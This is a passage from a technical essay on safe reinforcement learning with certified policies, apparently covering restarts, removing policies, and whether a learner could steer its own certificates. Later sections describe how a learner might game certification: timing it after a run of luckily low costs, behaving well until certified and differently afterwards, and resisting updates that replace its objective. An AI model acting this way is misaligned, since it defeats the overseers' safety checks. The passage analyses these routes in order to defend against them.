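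This theorem supports restarting as a way to limit lost reward, but it doesn't show that the learner stays safe. A change just after a restart could make a certified policy unsafe for up to 12,000 steps. A restart also discards all the expansions, so a safe learner would have to start again from its baseline, which the change may have made unsafe too.

A safety guarantee would need a limit on how fast costs can change. If a policy's expected cost can rise by at most v per step and its certified margin is g, the certificate is valid for g/v steps. With a margin of 0.1 and a maximum rise of 0.00001 per step, that is 10,000 steps. Under this assumption, epochs could not keep doubling in length, because they would eventually run longer than the certificates are valid.

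### Removing policies at once

A designer might want the learner to remove a policy as soon as new data makes it look unsafe, but to add policies only between epochs. This seems sensible because adding a policy requires a new proof and removing one doesn't.

None of the algorithms in the table uses this rule. StageOpt never removes a policy from its safe set. OptPess-LP can return to its baseline, and SOOPER can return to its prior policy. This resembles the first half of the rule, but neither algorithm has a theorem about the asymmetric rule.

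If the environment doesn't change and the confidence bounds are valid, a certified policy is safe, and removing it gains nothing. If new data really contradict a certificate, some assumption has failed. The removal rule therefore protects against wrong assumptions. It would be best to remove a policy only when its new confidence interval lies entirely above the limit, or at least no longer overlaps the old one. If a rise in the upper bound were enough, the rule would remove safe policies by chance. If epochs double in length, a policy removed by mistake near the start of the last epoch would be missing for half the run.

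Removals can also spread. In the dial example, the learner used the score of setting 2 to certify setting 5, and then used setting 5 to certify setting 6. If the score of setting 2 turns out to be wrong, the learner must remove both 5 and 6 unless it can certify setting 5 from that setting's own measurements. Finally, the learner needs another safe policy to follow after a removal. A robot halfway across a room can't stop following its policy unless another policy is safe from that position.

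### Could a learner steer its next certificate?

The learner's behaviour in one epoch determines the data for the next certification. Whether it could exploit this depends on what it is trying to maximise. An agent can explore within an episode, to gain information that will help it later in that episode, or across episodes, giving up reward now for the sake of later episodes. The same distinction applies to epochs.

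Suppose policy A earns a reward of 1 per step. Policy B earns only 0.9, but the data from running it would be enough to certify a third policy that earns 2. Over a single epoch of n steps, A is better by 0.1n. Over two epochs, B followed by the new policy earns 2.9n, while A earns 2n. A learner that maximizes reward only within the current epoch picks A, and one that maximizes it across both epochs picks B. Here the designer wants the learner to plan ahead. StageOpt and ActSafe also give up reward to enlarge their safe sets, but they follow the designer's rule for which data to collect rather than calculating how a larger set would raise their own later reward.

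Ordinary training may not produce learners that plan across epochs. An algorithm that adjusts a policy according to its reward within each episode gives the policy no reason to sacrifice any of that reward for later episodes. An agent with a lasting objective of its own would have a reason, because it would benefit from updates that made it better at pursuing that objective and lose from updates that replaced the objective. The line between the two kinds of exploration is less clear when a system learns continuously while in use.

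A learner that plans across epochs might avoid evidence against a dangerous policy in order to get it certified. Pessimism largely prevents this, because a policy stays uncertified if it uses a state-action pair the learner has avoided.

A more promising way for the learner to get an unsafe policy certified is to choose when certification happens. Under UCRL2's rule, it can end an epoch by visiting a particular state-action pair often enough, so it could wait for a run of luckily low costs before doing so. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe policy, choosing the best of 20 independent tests raises that chance to 64 per cent. (Repeated looks at the same growing data set raise it by less.) Confidence intervals that hold at every step, like those of C-UCRL, remove this advantage. The narrower intervals for twenty updates remove it only if the designer fixes the dates and sample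 sizes beforehand. So part of the benefit of making fewer confidence statements is available only if the learner can't influence when they apply.

A policy might also behave well until it is certified and differently afterwards, but only if it can tell the two periods apart. If the state includes the date, a learner that counts visits has no data on later dates and won't certify what the policy does then. A neural network or a Lipschitz rule might treat tomorrow as similar to today and miss the change in behavior.

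The surest protection is to certify policies only from data the learner had no part in choosing, such as data from C-UCRL's baseline phases. By the first calculation, regret then grows as T^(2/3) at best, instead of √T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this means a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000.
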